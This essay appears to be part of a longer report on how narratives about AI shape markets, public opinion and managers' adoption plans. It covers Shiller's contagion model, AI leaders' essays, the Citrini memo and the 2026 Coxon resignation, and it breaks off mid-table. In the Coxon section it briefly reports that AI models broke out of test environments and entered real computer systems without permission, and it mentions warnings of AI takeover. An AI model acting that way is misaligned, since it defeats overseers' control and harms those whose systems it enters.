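Sociologists have studied how promises about a technology affect its development before anyone knows whether the promises are true. Borup, Brown and colleagues reviewed this work in *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (2006). A promise attracts money, staff and official approval, which make it more likely that somebody will fulfil it. The standard example is Moore's law, Gordon Moore's 1965 prediction that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling. Chipmakers then planned their research to keep up with the prediction because each assumed its rivals would.

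Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim study visions on a larger scale, which they call "sociotechnical imaginaries". These are shared pictures of a desirable future that people expect science and technology to deliver, and that institutions back and act out in public. They introduced the term in 2009 to compare nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. American officials presented themselves as keeping a dangerous technology contained, while South Korean officials presented it as a way to develop the nation. Both pictures included a view of who should be in charge. An imaginary has to be desirable, so Amodei's country of geniuses qualifies but the darker ending of *AI 2027* doesn't.

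The economist Robert Shiller wanted to know why some stories spread and others don't. In *Narrative Economics* (2017) he borrowed a model from the study of epidemics. Let S be the share of people who haven't yet heard a story, I the share who are telling it, c the rate at which it catches on and r the rate at which tellers lose interest. The share telling it then changes at the rate

dI/dt = cSI − rI,

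and grows as long as cS is greater than r. If c is 0.5 a day and r is 0.1, it grows until four-fifths of people have heard the story. Whether the story is true doesn't appear in the equation, and matters only if it affects how readily people repeat it or how soon they drop it.

The model's weakness is that nobody knows c or r until a story has spread, so the model can explain any success afterwards. It also can't show whether a story changed the economy or the economy made people receptive to the story, as Shiller acknowledges.

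### Two studies of what AI leaders say

Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, applies Jasanoff and Kim's idea to two hopeful essays from autumn 2024: Altman's *The Intelligence Age*, of about 1,000 words, and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, about ten times as long. Barkett uses critical discourse analysis, a close reading of what a text assumes, what it leaves out and whom it puts in charge, and finds the same four moves in both essays.

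| Move | Altman | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| Disown the role of prophet, then take it | Grants in a sentence that the story won't be entirely positive | Criticises AI leaders who talk like prophets, then predicts doubled lifespans |
| Present AI as where history was going anyway | Runs from the Stone Age to the "Intelligence Age" | Says AI will speed humanity towards the democracy it was already heading for |
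| Admit a risk, then override it | Says jobs will change, but nobody misses being a lamplighter | Lists limits on progress, then predicts up to a century of biology in a decade |
| Make the firm necessary without promoting it | Says "we" for humanity and the industry alike | Barely mentions Anthropic |

Neither essay discusses competitors, revenue or investors. Barkett thinks rivals would normally try to sound different, and concludes that the essays are alike at least partly because of the position the two men's companies are in, not just because of the men's own choices. Two essays are weak evidence for this, especially since Barkett picked them for being the same kind of text. The heads of drug companies may well write in the same way. Barkett admits that there was no comparable AI company for contrast, and that the analysis covers the text of the essays, not whether readers believed them.

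The third move is also harder to establish than the others. By Barkett's own test, a concession is sincere if it narrows the claims that follow. Some of Amodei's concessions do this. He predicts decades of progress in 5 to 10 years, rather than overnight, because cells and clinical trials are slow.

In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) tries to explain why artificial general intelligence attracts so much money when researchers don't agree on what the term means. OpenAI raised up to $40bn in April 2025, largely to build it. Ordinary hype grows around a product and collapses when the product disappoints. The consultancy Gartner draws this pattern as a "hype cycle", which critics consider too simple and a poor guide to decisions. In "deep hype", attention and investment continue because the promises are so vast and far off that they can't disappoint anyone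 yet.

In a theoretical paper, Belsunces Gonçalves collected statements by AI leaders and sorted the uncertainties in them into nine kinds. Four concern what the technology is, what it is for, when it will arrive and how it will make money. The other five concern its consequences for government, the economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics. He argues that each kind leaves room for another hopeful or frightening story, and that this suits venture capitalists, who make many risky bets and need only a few to pay off enormously. One of his examples is a report that OpenAI and Microsoft had defined artificial general intelligence as a system that earns $100bn in profit.

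Deep hype describes loose talk about "abundance" and colonising the galaxy quite well, but it fits *AI 2027* and Amodei's jobs forecast badly, because both give dates by which they can be publicly proved wrong. The paper also treats general AI as almost entirely speculative, which looked more reasonable in 2025 than it does after this autumn's results. It places Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants to shut down AI development, in the same political programme as the investor Marc Andreessen, who regards any slowdown as a form of murder. If demands for a ban and demands for no restraint both support the theory, it is hard to think of anything an AI leader could say that would count against it.

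### The essays of February 2026

Shumer posted his essay on the social network X in the second week of February. It had over 20 million views within a day and 65 million within two, according to Business AI's *"Something Big Is Happening" Is Worth Reading, Not Swallowing Whole*. X counts a view each time a post appears on a screen, so an unknown but certainly much smaller number of people read all 5,000 words.

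Throughout the essay, Shumer tells readers what to do. He urges them to pay $20 a month for the best version of ChatGPT or Claude, spend an hour a day experimenting, save money, follow him for advice on new models and send the essay to someone they care about. That last request directly raises c, the contagion rate in Shiller's model. Shumer also mentions that investors had wiped $1 trillion off the value of software companies in a week, using their fear as evidence for an account that was likely to make more people afraid.

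Worries about AI were already depressing share prices ten days before the second essay appeared. On 12 February the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell by 1.6% as investors sold shares in businesses that AI might hurt, Choe (2026) reported in *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again*.

On Sunday 22 February, Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, released *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, written with Alap Shah. It is framed as a memo from June 2028, when unemployment is 10.2% and the S&P 500 has fallen by 38%. Companies replace office workers with AI agents and spend the savings on more AI, which leads to more layoffs. Agents also destroy the businesses of middlemen such as the food delivery company DoorDash. The preface, quoted in OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, calls it "a scenario, not a prediction". One blog, *A financial-history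 thought experiment from the future* (2026), repeats a figure of more than 20 million views for the memo but gives no source.

On Monday the Dow Jones index fell 822 points, or 1.7%, and the S&P 500 fell 1%. City AM's *Citrini Research report rattles markets as AI fears deepen tech sell-off* blames the Citrini essay for a sharp fall in technology shares. CBA Newsroom's *US stocks drop as investors weigh AI, tariff impact* (2026) lists tariffs first, citing President Trump's weekend announcement that a new tariff would be 15% rather than 10%. Wealth Professional's *Stocks discover there is no “Liberation Day” from tariffs or AI risk* reports that IBM lost 13% after Anthropic described new features of its programming tool, and that traders were citing Citrini. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) says this may have been the first dip partly caused by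 self-published fiction.

Nobody has shown how much of the fall was due to the essay. An economist could estimate this better by comparing the companies the essay named with similar ones it didn't, since tariffs and Anthropic's announcement should have affected both groups about equally.

In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, the economist Paul Krugman asks why an essay with no new facts could move prices. He compares it to Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion, which he says panicked thousands of Americans because depression and approaching war had already put them on edge. He thinks tariffs and the threat of war with Iran had put investors on edge in the same way. His explanation is plausible, but the comparison is weaker than it looks, because media historians have argued that few people heard the broadcast and that newspapers greatly exaggerated the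 panic.

Krugman is sure that Citrini is wrong about the economy, because lower prices would let other people spend more. He allows that heavily indebted losers might have to cut their spending by more than the winners increase theirs, but he sees no evidence of such debts. Citrini's scenario depends on them, as laid-off professionals default on their mortgages and software companies default on their loans. The two sides therefore disagree largely about who owes how much to whom, which investors can look up.

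Within days Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a reply by Frank Flight, which Lichtenberg (2026) summarised in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*. Flight pointed out that job advertisements for software engineers were up 11% on the year before and that daily use of AI at work was stable. He also argued that replacing office workers would take far more computing power than anyone has. He expected demand to push up the price of computing, and companies to keep their workers wherever AI cost more.

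The argument about price is good as long as computing power stays scarce. The figures for early 2026 are weak evidence about 2028. Flight otherwise relied on analogies with steam engines, the internet and Microsoft Office. Like Shumer's analogy with Covid, these are flawed because the author chose the cases. Lichtenberg also mentions a possibility between a crash and a boom, which economists call the Engels pause, after Friedrich Engels. In early industrial Britain, output per person grew for decades while wages stagnated.

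A publisher can spread conflicting accounts without believing either of them. Fortune, which carried that summary, had published a shortened version of Shumer's essay on 11 February. On 20 February it published a reply, *Something big is happening in AI* (Chilson and Frazier, 2026), which called his tone and conclusions irresponsible.

### The alarm of autumn 2026

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that the people developing AI sincerely thought it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The post had more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*.

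Coxon had no public profile, and his message was not new. In 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives, including Altman and Amodei, had signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* compares his resignation to a match dropped on a pile of worrying developments. Both companies had recently disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments or got into real computer systems without permission. In Shiller's terms, these incidents had probably raised the rate at which a warning would spread.

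Coxon says he decided on his own to resign, then asked friends and people in AI safety for advice. They shared his posts, as did researchers at nonprofit groups, some of whose funders have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and worries a lot about AI. His critics call this a coordinated plot to win regulation that favours the biggest companies. Organised sharing did help spread the message, but campaigners share things they agree with, so the sharing doesn't show that anybody planned the resignation.

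The claim became simpler as it spread. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes Evan Hubinger's reply agreeing with Coxon, in which he gave an estimate of more than 10%. That estimate covered "the next decade", which ends about six years after Coxon's deadline. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that Coxon told CNN there was no risk of extinction "right now". He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but that he was worried about what the pressure to race would lead to. Someone who saw only the line about killing us all would have missed these qualifications.

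Politicians and executives responded within days. The heads of the laboratories appealed for a slowdown, Trump said a "strong and smart" president was the only guardrail America needed, and China dismissed the American executives' worries as fearmongering.

At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November, Christiano warned of an AI takeover within three years. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said there that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to control it. On 24 November Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Some of the anonymous insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others thought training should stop. Readers cannot tell whether "many" meant a few dozen people or most of the staff.

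Between these events Anthropic held the largest initial public offering in history. Ten weeks of headlines about the danger of its product killing everyone had evidently not deterred investors. They valued the company at $1.5 trillion at first and $1.3 trillion by the end of the first day of trading, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026).

### Who gains from alarm and from reassurance

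Some critics think that alarm about AI benefits the companies that build it. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, argues that the people who predict superintelligence most loudly are the ones building it. In this account, warning of a catastrophe lets them present themselves as reluctant guardians, a role that calls for huge investment and little regulation. Belsunces Gonçalves uses the phrase "wishful worries" for imagined threats that draw attention away from present ones.

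The charge is much more plausible for job loss than for extinction. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) explains that Anthropic earns most of its money from business customers, and telling employers that AI can do the work of half their junior staff gives them a good idea of how much they would save. Warning them that AI might cause human extinction is unlikely to help sell software, and it invites regulators to step in. It may still attract investors who see danger as a sign that the technology is powerful, and ambitious researchers who want to work on something historic.

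Shumer sells an AI product and ended up with a far larger audience. In 2024 he had announced a "top open-source model" that didn't live up to that description. But his description of agents finishing hours of programming work fits METR's measurements reasonably well.

Others have paid for their warnings. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have become his. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. (OpenAI later let him keep them.)

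Coxon made a real sacrifice, but he kept his shares in OpenAI. According to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*, when a Stanford professor asked him why he hadn't given them up, he agreed that they were "blood money" but said he liked money. After a few days of ridicule, he promised to donate their whole value to AI safety organisations. The shares damaged his image more than his argument, because the halt he was asking for would probably have made them less valuable.

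There is also some evidence that Anthropic's employees were sincere. In NPR's *Machine Gods* (2026), the journalist Kevin Roose reads from notes he made in 2023, when Anthropic had 150 employees in a cramped office. He had found "nothing fake or cynical" about their worry, and doubted that anyone should invest in such a company. These are one reporter's impressions, and his co-host's fiancé works for Anthropic, but he wrote the notes before the company's financial success.

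How much a speaker stands to lose by giving a warning matters, because the warning is evidence of danger only if the speaker would have been less likely to give it had there been no danger. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is real. If a company that profits from alarm had an 80% chance of issuing a warning if the danger were real and a 60% chance if it weren't, its warning should raise that estimate from 10% to only about 13%. If an employee had a 20% chance of resigning in protest if the danger were real and a 5% chance if it weren't, the resignation should raise the estimate from 10% to about 31%.

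These numbers are invented, and the last one is generous. AI companies employ thousands of people, so a few of them would probably resign in alarm whatever the truth. Also, a sacrifice shows only that the speaker believes the claim. In 2011 followers of the American preacher Harold Camping spent their savings because they were certain the world would end that May.

Reassuring accounts deserve the same suspicion. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, said he admired Coxon's courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible. Nvidia would sell fewer chips if the laboratories slowed down. Narayanan and Kapoor made their names by criticising hype about AI and would lose some credibility if the hype came true. Citadel Securities' interest is less clear, because it makes money when people trade, whether they are calm or panicking. People risk very little by saying that things will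 be fine, so Coxon has few counterparts among those who offer reassurance. The nearest is perhaps Peter McCrory, who reported no material rise in unemployment from AI while working for the chief executive who had forecast one.

A source's motives matter most when nobody can check the claim. Anyone can look up Flight's figures on job advertisements, so his employer's interests hardly affect how much to trust them. Motives matter much more for METR's finding that Anthropic is speeding up its own research, because Anthropic removed the best evidence for it. They also matter more for the claims of the anonymous staff in Axios, whose motives and sacrifices are equally hidden.

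### What the public believes

Most Americans are worried about AI. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of adults, including majorities of both parties, said that AI was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll the month before, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. A single poll can't show a change, so this figure can't be credited to Coxon. "Somewhat concerned" is also a mild answer, which people can give while thinking extinction very unlikely.

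In Ipsos's 2026 survey of 32 countries, people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America were more nervous. Many of the alarming stories come from California and spread everywhere in the same words, so their content can't be the only thing that determines how people feel about them.

Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026) compares the company's staff with the public. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, but 91% of the staff who responded expected it to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39% of American adults. The groups therefore differ mostly in their accounts of the next few years. People who expect great things of AI are more likely to join Anthropic, and some staff own shares in it, which are reasons to discount the staff's view. However, Anthropic polled both groups in August,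 just before AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem and helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so the staff seem to have been nearer the truth on this question.

O'Sullivan and Belsunces Gonçalves claim that talk of extinction distracts from harm that AI is doing now, such as biased decisions and the surveillance of warehouse workers. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people, they showed participants news headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, its immediate effects on society or its benefits, then asked them how worried they were about various dangers.

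The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. Whichever headlines they saw, participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe. This is strong evidence against the idea that ordinary people have a fixed amount of worry to divide between the two. However, participants answered right after seeing a few headlines, which is very different from seeing months of coverage like this autumn's.

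The experiments also can't show how governments divide their attention, and officials have limited time and money. O'Sullivan points to Britain's taskforce on extreme risks and to President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which put its strictest duties on the developers of the largest models. The taskforce grew into a permanent institute. The American example is weaker because Trump revoked the order in January 2025, almost a year before O'Sullivan's essay appeared.

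## Experiments on how information about AI changes managers' plans

Managers who closely follow news about AI probably work at firms that use AI heavily, but this doesn't show that the news persuaded them. A software company's chief executive reads about AI because the company already uses it, and a manager whose boss wants a chatbot will start reading about chatbots. Firms that hear more about AI are also likely to be larger and richer and to employ more technical people, and any of these differences could raise adoption regardless of the news. It is just as hard to tell whether firms copy each other. If two bakeries buy the same ordering software in the same month, one may have copied the other, or the same salesman may have visited both.

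Economists get round this with information experiments. They give a randomly chosen group of managers a fact or a message, give the others nothing or something neutral, and then ask everyone about their plans. Because chance alone decides who gets the message, the groups should be alike on average in everything else, including how much they already knew. If their plans differ by more than luck would produce, the message caused the difference. Researchers can check whether the groups were alike at the start by comparing their answers to questions asked before the message.

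### Three two-minute videos

*Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* (Merritt, Dominski and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment that comes closest to testing how an account of AI's future affects managers. The researchers recruited about 2,000 people who supervise staff, half in the United States and half in Britain, through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer research surveys. In November 2025 each manager described their team and its use of AI, watched one of three videos of about two minutes, and answered questions about the next year.

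The experiment randomly assigned 40% of the managers to a neutral video about AI companies and where they are headquartered, and another 30% to a video on productivity. The narrator of the productivity video said that programmers with AI assistants finished tasks 56% faster and that AI could add 7% to the world's output within a decade. The video ended by suggesting that adopting AI could put the viewer's team at the forefront.

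The remaining 30% saw a video on job displacement. The same narrator cited the 13% relative fall in young people's employment that Brynjolfsson and colleagues had found by 2025, and a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could expose 300 million jobs to automation. The video ended with a warning that adopting AI could displace roles in the viewer's team and put people out of work.

The video exaggerated some of its sources' claims. Ford's chief executive had said that AI would replace half of white-collar workers, but the narrator said "over half". The narrator also said that a single industrial robot cuts local employment and wages by about 1%, when the research had measured the effect of one more robot per thousand workers. The video was less accurate than a good summary of the evidence, but fairly similar to the claims about AI that managers usually come across.

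| Change compared with the neutral video, in standard deviations | Job-displacement video | Productivity video |
|---|---|---|
| Plans to adopt or expand AI | −0.43 | +0.03 |
| Willingness to argue for more AI | −0.46 | +0.11 |
| Staff numbers the manager would choose | −0.21 | −0.08 |
| Willingness to argue for hiring and against layoffs | 0.00 | −0.07 |

A standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary. If the answers follow a bell curve, about two in three managers who saw the displacement video were less keen on AI than the average manager who saw the neutral one, and 58% wanted fewer staff than that average manager did. Both figures would be about 50% if the displacement video had no effect.

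This is a large effect for two minutes of video. Merritt and colleagues point out that similar experiments on climate policy, immigration and redistribution changed people's views much less. But about 70% of the managers had expected their team to use more AI in the coming year, and fewer than 3% had expected less, so most of those who lowered their answers had probably become less eager about AI rather than hostile to it.

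The productivity video had no clear effect on average. Willingness to argue for AI rose by 0.11, which is borderline statistically significant. The rise came mostly from managers whose teams seldom used AI, among whom it was about 0.2. The other managers had little to learn from the video, since three-quarters of all the managers already thought AI was good for their team's work.

Managers may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted, but that can't be the whole explanation, because both videos ended with an obvious hint and only one changed plans much. The displacement video affected managers even though they rated it lower than the neutral one on a combined score for novelty, credibility, lack of bias and agreement, so they weren't simply trusting what they saw.

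### Why alarm reduced both plans

The managers who saw the displacement video wanted to buy less AI and employ fewer people. According to the job-loss account, firms that learn what AI can do will also employ fewer people, but they will buy more AI.

After the video, the managers thought AI had smaller benefits and greater risks. The researchers calculated that the change in perceived benefits accounts for about 40% of the fall in adoption plans, and the change in perceived risks for another 30%. These shares are rough, because the managers answered the questions about benefits and risks after stating their plans, and some may have adjusted their beliefs to justify those plans.

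The same two beliefs explain only about a fifth of the fall in staffing plans. Concern for employees doesn't explain the rest, because the video increased that concern and the more concerned managers wanted more staff.

Merritt and colleagues suspect that the video left managers generally uncertain. This would make sense, because someone who no longer knows what their team will look like in two years has a reason to put off anything that is hard to undo. For example, the head of an insurance claims team might have a vacancy to fill and a proposal for an AI tool. Hiring someone and then dismissing them is expensive and unpleasant, and so is retraining everyone to use a tool and then abandoning it, while waiting six months does fairly little harm. Uncertainty would also fit the finding that managers who had been planning to expand their teams cut their AI plans the most. But the researchers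 didn't measure uncertainty, so this explanation is still a plausible guess.

The fall in staffing plans also came mainly from the American managers. Among the British managers it was small enough to be due to chance, although the gap between the countries narrows once the researchers adjust for differences in the managers' attitudes and their firms' AI policies.

If the result holds up, it may help explain why Danish employers that had adopted chatbots cut young staff no more than other employers did. That pattern would appear if alarm made managers hire less without making them buy more AI. The experiment only weakly supports this explanation, because its main staffing question covered the team's most common roles, not junior roles in particular.

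*Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) reports a summer 2026 survey that asked directly about junior staff. The respondents were managers, mostly chief executives, at 1,435 German manufacturing, technology and professional services firms. They were not shown a video. They expected AI to reduce their hiring of both entry-level and experienced staff over the next two years, with a larger reduction for entry-level staff. Rost and Stephany had instead predicted that demand for experienced staff would rise, because firms would want them to supervise the AI.

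Their experiment varied the type of work, not the information. Half the managers imagined a lasting need for extra capacity on standardised tasks, and the rest imagined the same need on tasks that require judgement and knowledge of the context. On a five-point scale, willingness to use AI instead of hiring a junior was 0.54 points lower for the tasks that require judgement. The type of task shouldn't matter this much if AI reduces demand for juniors simply by making each of them more productive. The result suggests that a warning about job losses will have different effects on a team that processes invoices and a team that advises clients, which a single video for all managers can't take into account.

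### Managers as gatekeepers

Merritt and colleagues call managers gatekeepers because a chief executive can buy AI for the whole company, but the head of each team strongly influences whether anyone works differently. They cite a study of football factories in Pakistan, where a new cutting method would have saved material. The cutters were paid by the piece, and the method slowed them down at first. They misled the owners about its value, and few factories adopted it.

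Stories about job losses could slow the spread of AI in the same way, even in companies whose executives are pushing for it. People who spread these stories would then be helping to delay the job losses they predict. Slower adoption would also support Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of slow diffusion.

But the experiment doesn't measure how much power these managers have. Merritt and colleagues use the phrase "middle managers", which only loosely fits a sample that runs from shift supervisors to top executives. On staff numbers, managers said what they would do if they had the authority, which many of them don't. The displacement video also had no effect on whether they would argue for hiring or against layoffs at an important meeting, which is the kind of influence a middle manager does have. A manager who decides against AI also can't easily stop staff from using a chatbot on their own.

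### What firms believe about their rivals

Other researchers have told firms how many of their competitors use AI, to find out whether one firm's adoption makes adoption more attractive to others, an effect called strategic complementarity. For example, a courier company might buy route-planning software because it fears that a rival with the software will undercut it, or because it takes the rival's purchase as a sign that the software works.

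In early 2025, Cullen, Faia and colleagues added an experiment to the Bank of Italy's annual survey of firms with at least 20 employees (*The Innovation Race*, 2025). About 3,000 firms guessed what share of similar companies used robots, AI or both. On average they guessed 24.6 percentage points too low, and only about one in twenty guessed clearly too high. Half the firms then saw the real share for their sector and size. Every firm forecast the share for 2027 and said whether it expected to use each technology by then.

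The correction raised the share of firms planning to use robots by 6.7 percentage points, from 37.6% to 44.3%. Plans to use AI hardly changed. The share rose by an estimated 2.1 points for predictive AI and fell by an estimated 0.2 points for generative AI, and either change could be due to chance.

Cullen and colleagues tested three technologies, so one positive result could be luck. But the rise in robot plans was larger, at 11.2 points, among the firms that had underestimated their rivals most, where a real effect should be strongest. Most firms filled in the survey by themselves and could go back and change their guess after seeing the right answer, and some evidently did. The researchers therefore measured the 24.6-point error only among firms that never saw the answer, and estimated the original guesses of the rest from their other characteristics. This makes comparisons between well-informed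 and badly informed firms less precise, but it doesn't affect the 6.7-point result.

In *Innovation without Borders?*, Baumann, Cullen and colleagues (2026) report a similar experiment, run at the end of 2025 with 3,316 firms in twelve euro-area countries. Their message was only about AI and gave the share of similar firms that had invested in it, both in the firm's own country and in Germany, France and Italy together. Firms had underestimated the share in their own country by 14 percentage points on average. Those that received the figures expected to devote 10.1% of their investment over the next year to AI, compared with 8.3% among the others, a difference of €18,000 for a firm that invests €1m a year.

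Baumann and colleagues separated the effects of domestic and foreign rivals by using the fact that firms had made different mistakes about adoption. Suppose two firms both think domestic adoption is 10 points lower than it is, and only one learns the truth. If that firm raises its forecast of rivals' adoption by 8 points and its own plans by 6, its plans rise by 6/8, or 0.75, points for each extra point of adoption it expects from rivals. Combining many such comparisons, they found that one extra point of expected domestic adoption raised a firm's own AI share of investment by 0.57 points.

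Expected adoption abroad had no clear effect, with an estimate of −0.22 and a wide margin of error. The message raised firms' forecasts by 4.3 points for domestic rivals and 3.3 for foreign ones. Multiplying these changes by their estimated effects gives 4.3 × 0.57 − 3.3 × 0.22, or about 1.7 points, close to the actual rise in plans of 1.8 points.

This evidence suggests that Portuguese manufacturers will respond to what other Portuguese manufacturers do and largely ignore what German ones do. Stories about American technology companies may influence them even less, but the experiment didn't test that.

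It isn't clear whether firms follow their rivals out of fear or because they learn from them. The euro-area response was about twice as strong in markets with many competitors as in markets with few, which suggests fear. But the estimate for crowded markets is unreliable, because the effects of expectations about domestic and foreign rivals are hard to separate there. In Italy the response was, if anything, stronger in markets with few competitors.

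### Why AI plans rose in one study and not in the other

| | Italy | Euro area |
|---|---|---|
| Time of survey | Early 2025 | End of 2025 |
| What firms learned | Share of similar firms using robots, AI or both | Share of similar firms investing in AI, at home and abroad |
| Question about plans | Will you use this technology by 2027? | What share of next year's investment will go to AI? |
| Effect on AI plans | Unclear | +1.8 points |

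The two results conflict less than they seem to, mainly because the questions differ. An Italian firm that already planned to try a chatbot would answer yes even if the message led it to spend five times as much on it. Most European firms also planned to spend something on AI, so the message could more easily change how much they spent than whether they spent anything. When Baumann and colleagues looked only at whether firms planned to invest, they estimated a response of 0.54, with a margin of error that included zero. Neither study, then, found a clear effect on a yes-or-no question.

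The Italian study could also have missed an effect of this size. Its message raised firms' forecasts of their rivals' adoption by 8.1 points. If each point raised a firm's own chance of adopting AI by 0.54 points, adoption plans should have risen by about 4.4 points. The study's estimates are consistent with rises of up to 7.4 points for predictive AI and 5.1 for generative AI, so they don't rule out such an increase.

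The Italian message may also have encouraged AI use less strongly. It gave one figure for robots and AI combined, which a factory owner could easily take as news about robots. About half of Italian firms already expected to use AI by 2027, so there were fewer to persuade. Cullen and colleagues also suggest that firms are cautious about copying rivals who are only experimenting. This explanation fits the euro-area result badly, because only 9% of firms there used AI to a significant degree, and the others still responded to news about their rivals.

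### How far a push could spread

If firms respond to one another, a policy that persuades some of them will also affect the rest. Suppose a tax break leads every firm in a country to raise its planned AI investment by 1 point. Each firm then sees its rivals doing more and adds 0.57 points. They all notice that increase too and add 0.57 × 0.57, or about 0.32 points. The total goes from 1 to 1.57, then 1.89, then 2.08, and the additions keep shrinking. If x is the final increase, it has to equal the original push plus the response to everyone else's increase:

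x = 1 + 0.57x, so x = 1 / (1 − 0.57) ≈ 2.3.

An initial push of 1 point would therefore end as a rise of about 2.3 points. Likewise, a scare that made every firm cut its plans by 1 point would end in a cut of about 2.3 points.

This assumes that firms notice what their rivals do, but the experiments give reason to doubt it. Firms in countries where many companies had invested in AI made barely higher guesses than firms in countries where few had. If firms notice only a fraction a of any change, the multiplier becomes 1 / (1 − 0.57a). Firms that received the real figures gave them a weight of about a third when revising their beliefs. With a at 0.35, the multiplier is only 1.25. It could rise towards 2.3 over several years as firms learn what others are doing, or quickly if a government publishes the figures, as both research teams recommend.

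The units of the 0.57 also don't match. It relates the share of rivals that invest in AI to the share of a firm's own budget that goes to AI. When firms that already invest in AI spend more on it, the number of firms investing doesn't change, so the increase can't feed back in the way the formula assumes. The yes-or-no figure of 0.54 has matching units and gives a multiplier of 2.2, but its 95% confidence interval runs from below zero to above 1. At 1 or more, each round is at least as large as the last and the formula no longer applies. Even the 0.57 could plausibly be anything from 0.24 to 0.90, which gives multipliers from 1.3 to nearly 10.

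The response also can't stay linear indefinitely, because a firm has a limited budget and other things to buy. The experiments are good evidence that firms in the same country influence one another's AI plans, but the multiplier of 2.3 is best treated as an illustration. Even a large multiplier wouldn't show that the investment was wise, since firms can follow rivals who know no more than they do, as happens with management fashions.

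### From plans to actions

Managers who say they will spend more on AI may not do so, so it is useful to check what their firms did later. In *Belief Updating and AI Adoption*, Menkhoff (2025) gave randomly chosen German firms information about AI's measured productivity gains and about adoption in their industry. The firms came to expect more from AI, but were no more certain about it. A year later, firms whose beliefs had shifted were more likely to have adopted AI, provided that the survey respondent had a lot of authority over decisions.

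This is the best evidence that information about AI changes what companies do. The condition makes sense, because giving information to someone who can't buy anything shouldn't lead to a purchase. It also qualifies the idea that managers are gatekeepers, since informing managers who have no real say may have little effect. But the result covers only some of the firms, and an effect found in part of a sample is more likely to be a fluke than one found in the whole sample.

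Menkhoff also found that firms already using AI cut their prices after receiving news about competitors, as one would expect if they feared losing their advantage. Firms that didn't yet use AI became more optimistic about their own business, perhaps because they took their rivals' adoption as a sign of what AI could do for them. Different firms may therefore have different motives for following rivals.

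*Beliefs about Bots* (2025) reports an experiment that compared German tax advisers' plans with their job advertisements. Employers who received information about automation in their profession raised their plans to adopt AI by 13% relative to the average, which is like going from 70 firms in every 100 to 79. But the information had no detectable effect on whether they posted vacancies between April and August 2025, and the estimate is precise enough to exclude even a moderate change. Five months is a short time, though, and a practice that buys software in the summer may not find that it needs fewer people until the following year.

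Information about automation made the tax advisers keener on AI but made the American and British managers less keen. The wording may explain part of this difference, because the managers had just heard that AI could put members of their own teams out of work. Another possible reason is that the owner of a tax practice keeps whatever money automation saves, while a team leader may lose the team and perhaps the job of leading it. If so, the job-loss account could encourage owners to adopt AI and make their managers resist it. To test this, researchers would have to show the same message to owners and managers in the same firms.

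### Short messages and full accounts

None of these experiments gave managers a complete account such as *AI 2027* or Narayanan and Kapoor's case for gradual change. The displacement video came closest, since it links AI to unemployment and draws a conclusion for the viewer's own team. The Italian and euro-area firms received a few sentences of statistics.

A single account can contain messages that have opposite effects on managers' plans. A manager who reads the Citrini memo, for example, gets a warning about jobs, which reduced AI plans in one experiment, and news that rivals are adopting AI, which increased them in another. Adding the two effects together wouldn't reliably predict the memo's overall effect, because the studies measured plans on different scales and a frightening story may change how people react to the facts in it.

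The managers in the comparison groups had also been reading about AI for years before they took part. The experiments therefore measure the effect of slightly more information, and can't show how much all the essays, interviews and headlines have already changed companies' plans. The effect of a single video may fade within weeks, while months of similar stories might have a larger effect or bore people.

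A better experiment would give each manager one of several full accounts, chosen at random, and then follow their companies' spending and payrolls for a year or two. Cullen and colleagues may be able to do part of this. The Bank of Italy surveys many of the same firms every year, and customs and tax records could show whether the firms that said they would use robots later bought any.

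## What organisations have done in expectation of AI

The managers in those experiments only stated their plans. Meanwhile, companies were cutting staff, freezing hiring and setting quotas for AI use, often before anyone could show that AI was doing the work.

### Job cuts ahead of the technology

Anticipatory layoffs are job cuts an organisation makes because it expects AI to do the work later, rather than because AI already does it. For example, a bank might close half its call centre because it expects a chatbot to answer half the calls next year. If that expectation is wrong, the bank will be short of staff.

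Babson College professor Thomas Davenport and Laks Srinivasan, who runs the Return on AI Institute, surveyed 1,006 senior executives about such cuts in December 2025. The executives came from 11 countries and 32 industries, according to HRTech Cube's *Study*. Work Forward's *The Self-Fulfilling AI Layoff Prophecy* reports their answers.

| What the organisation had done | Share |
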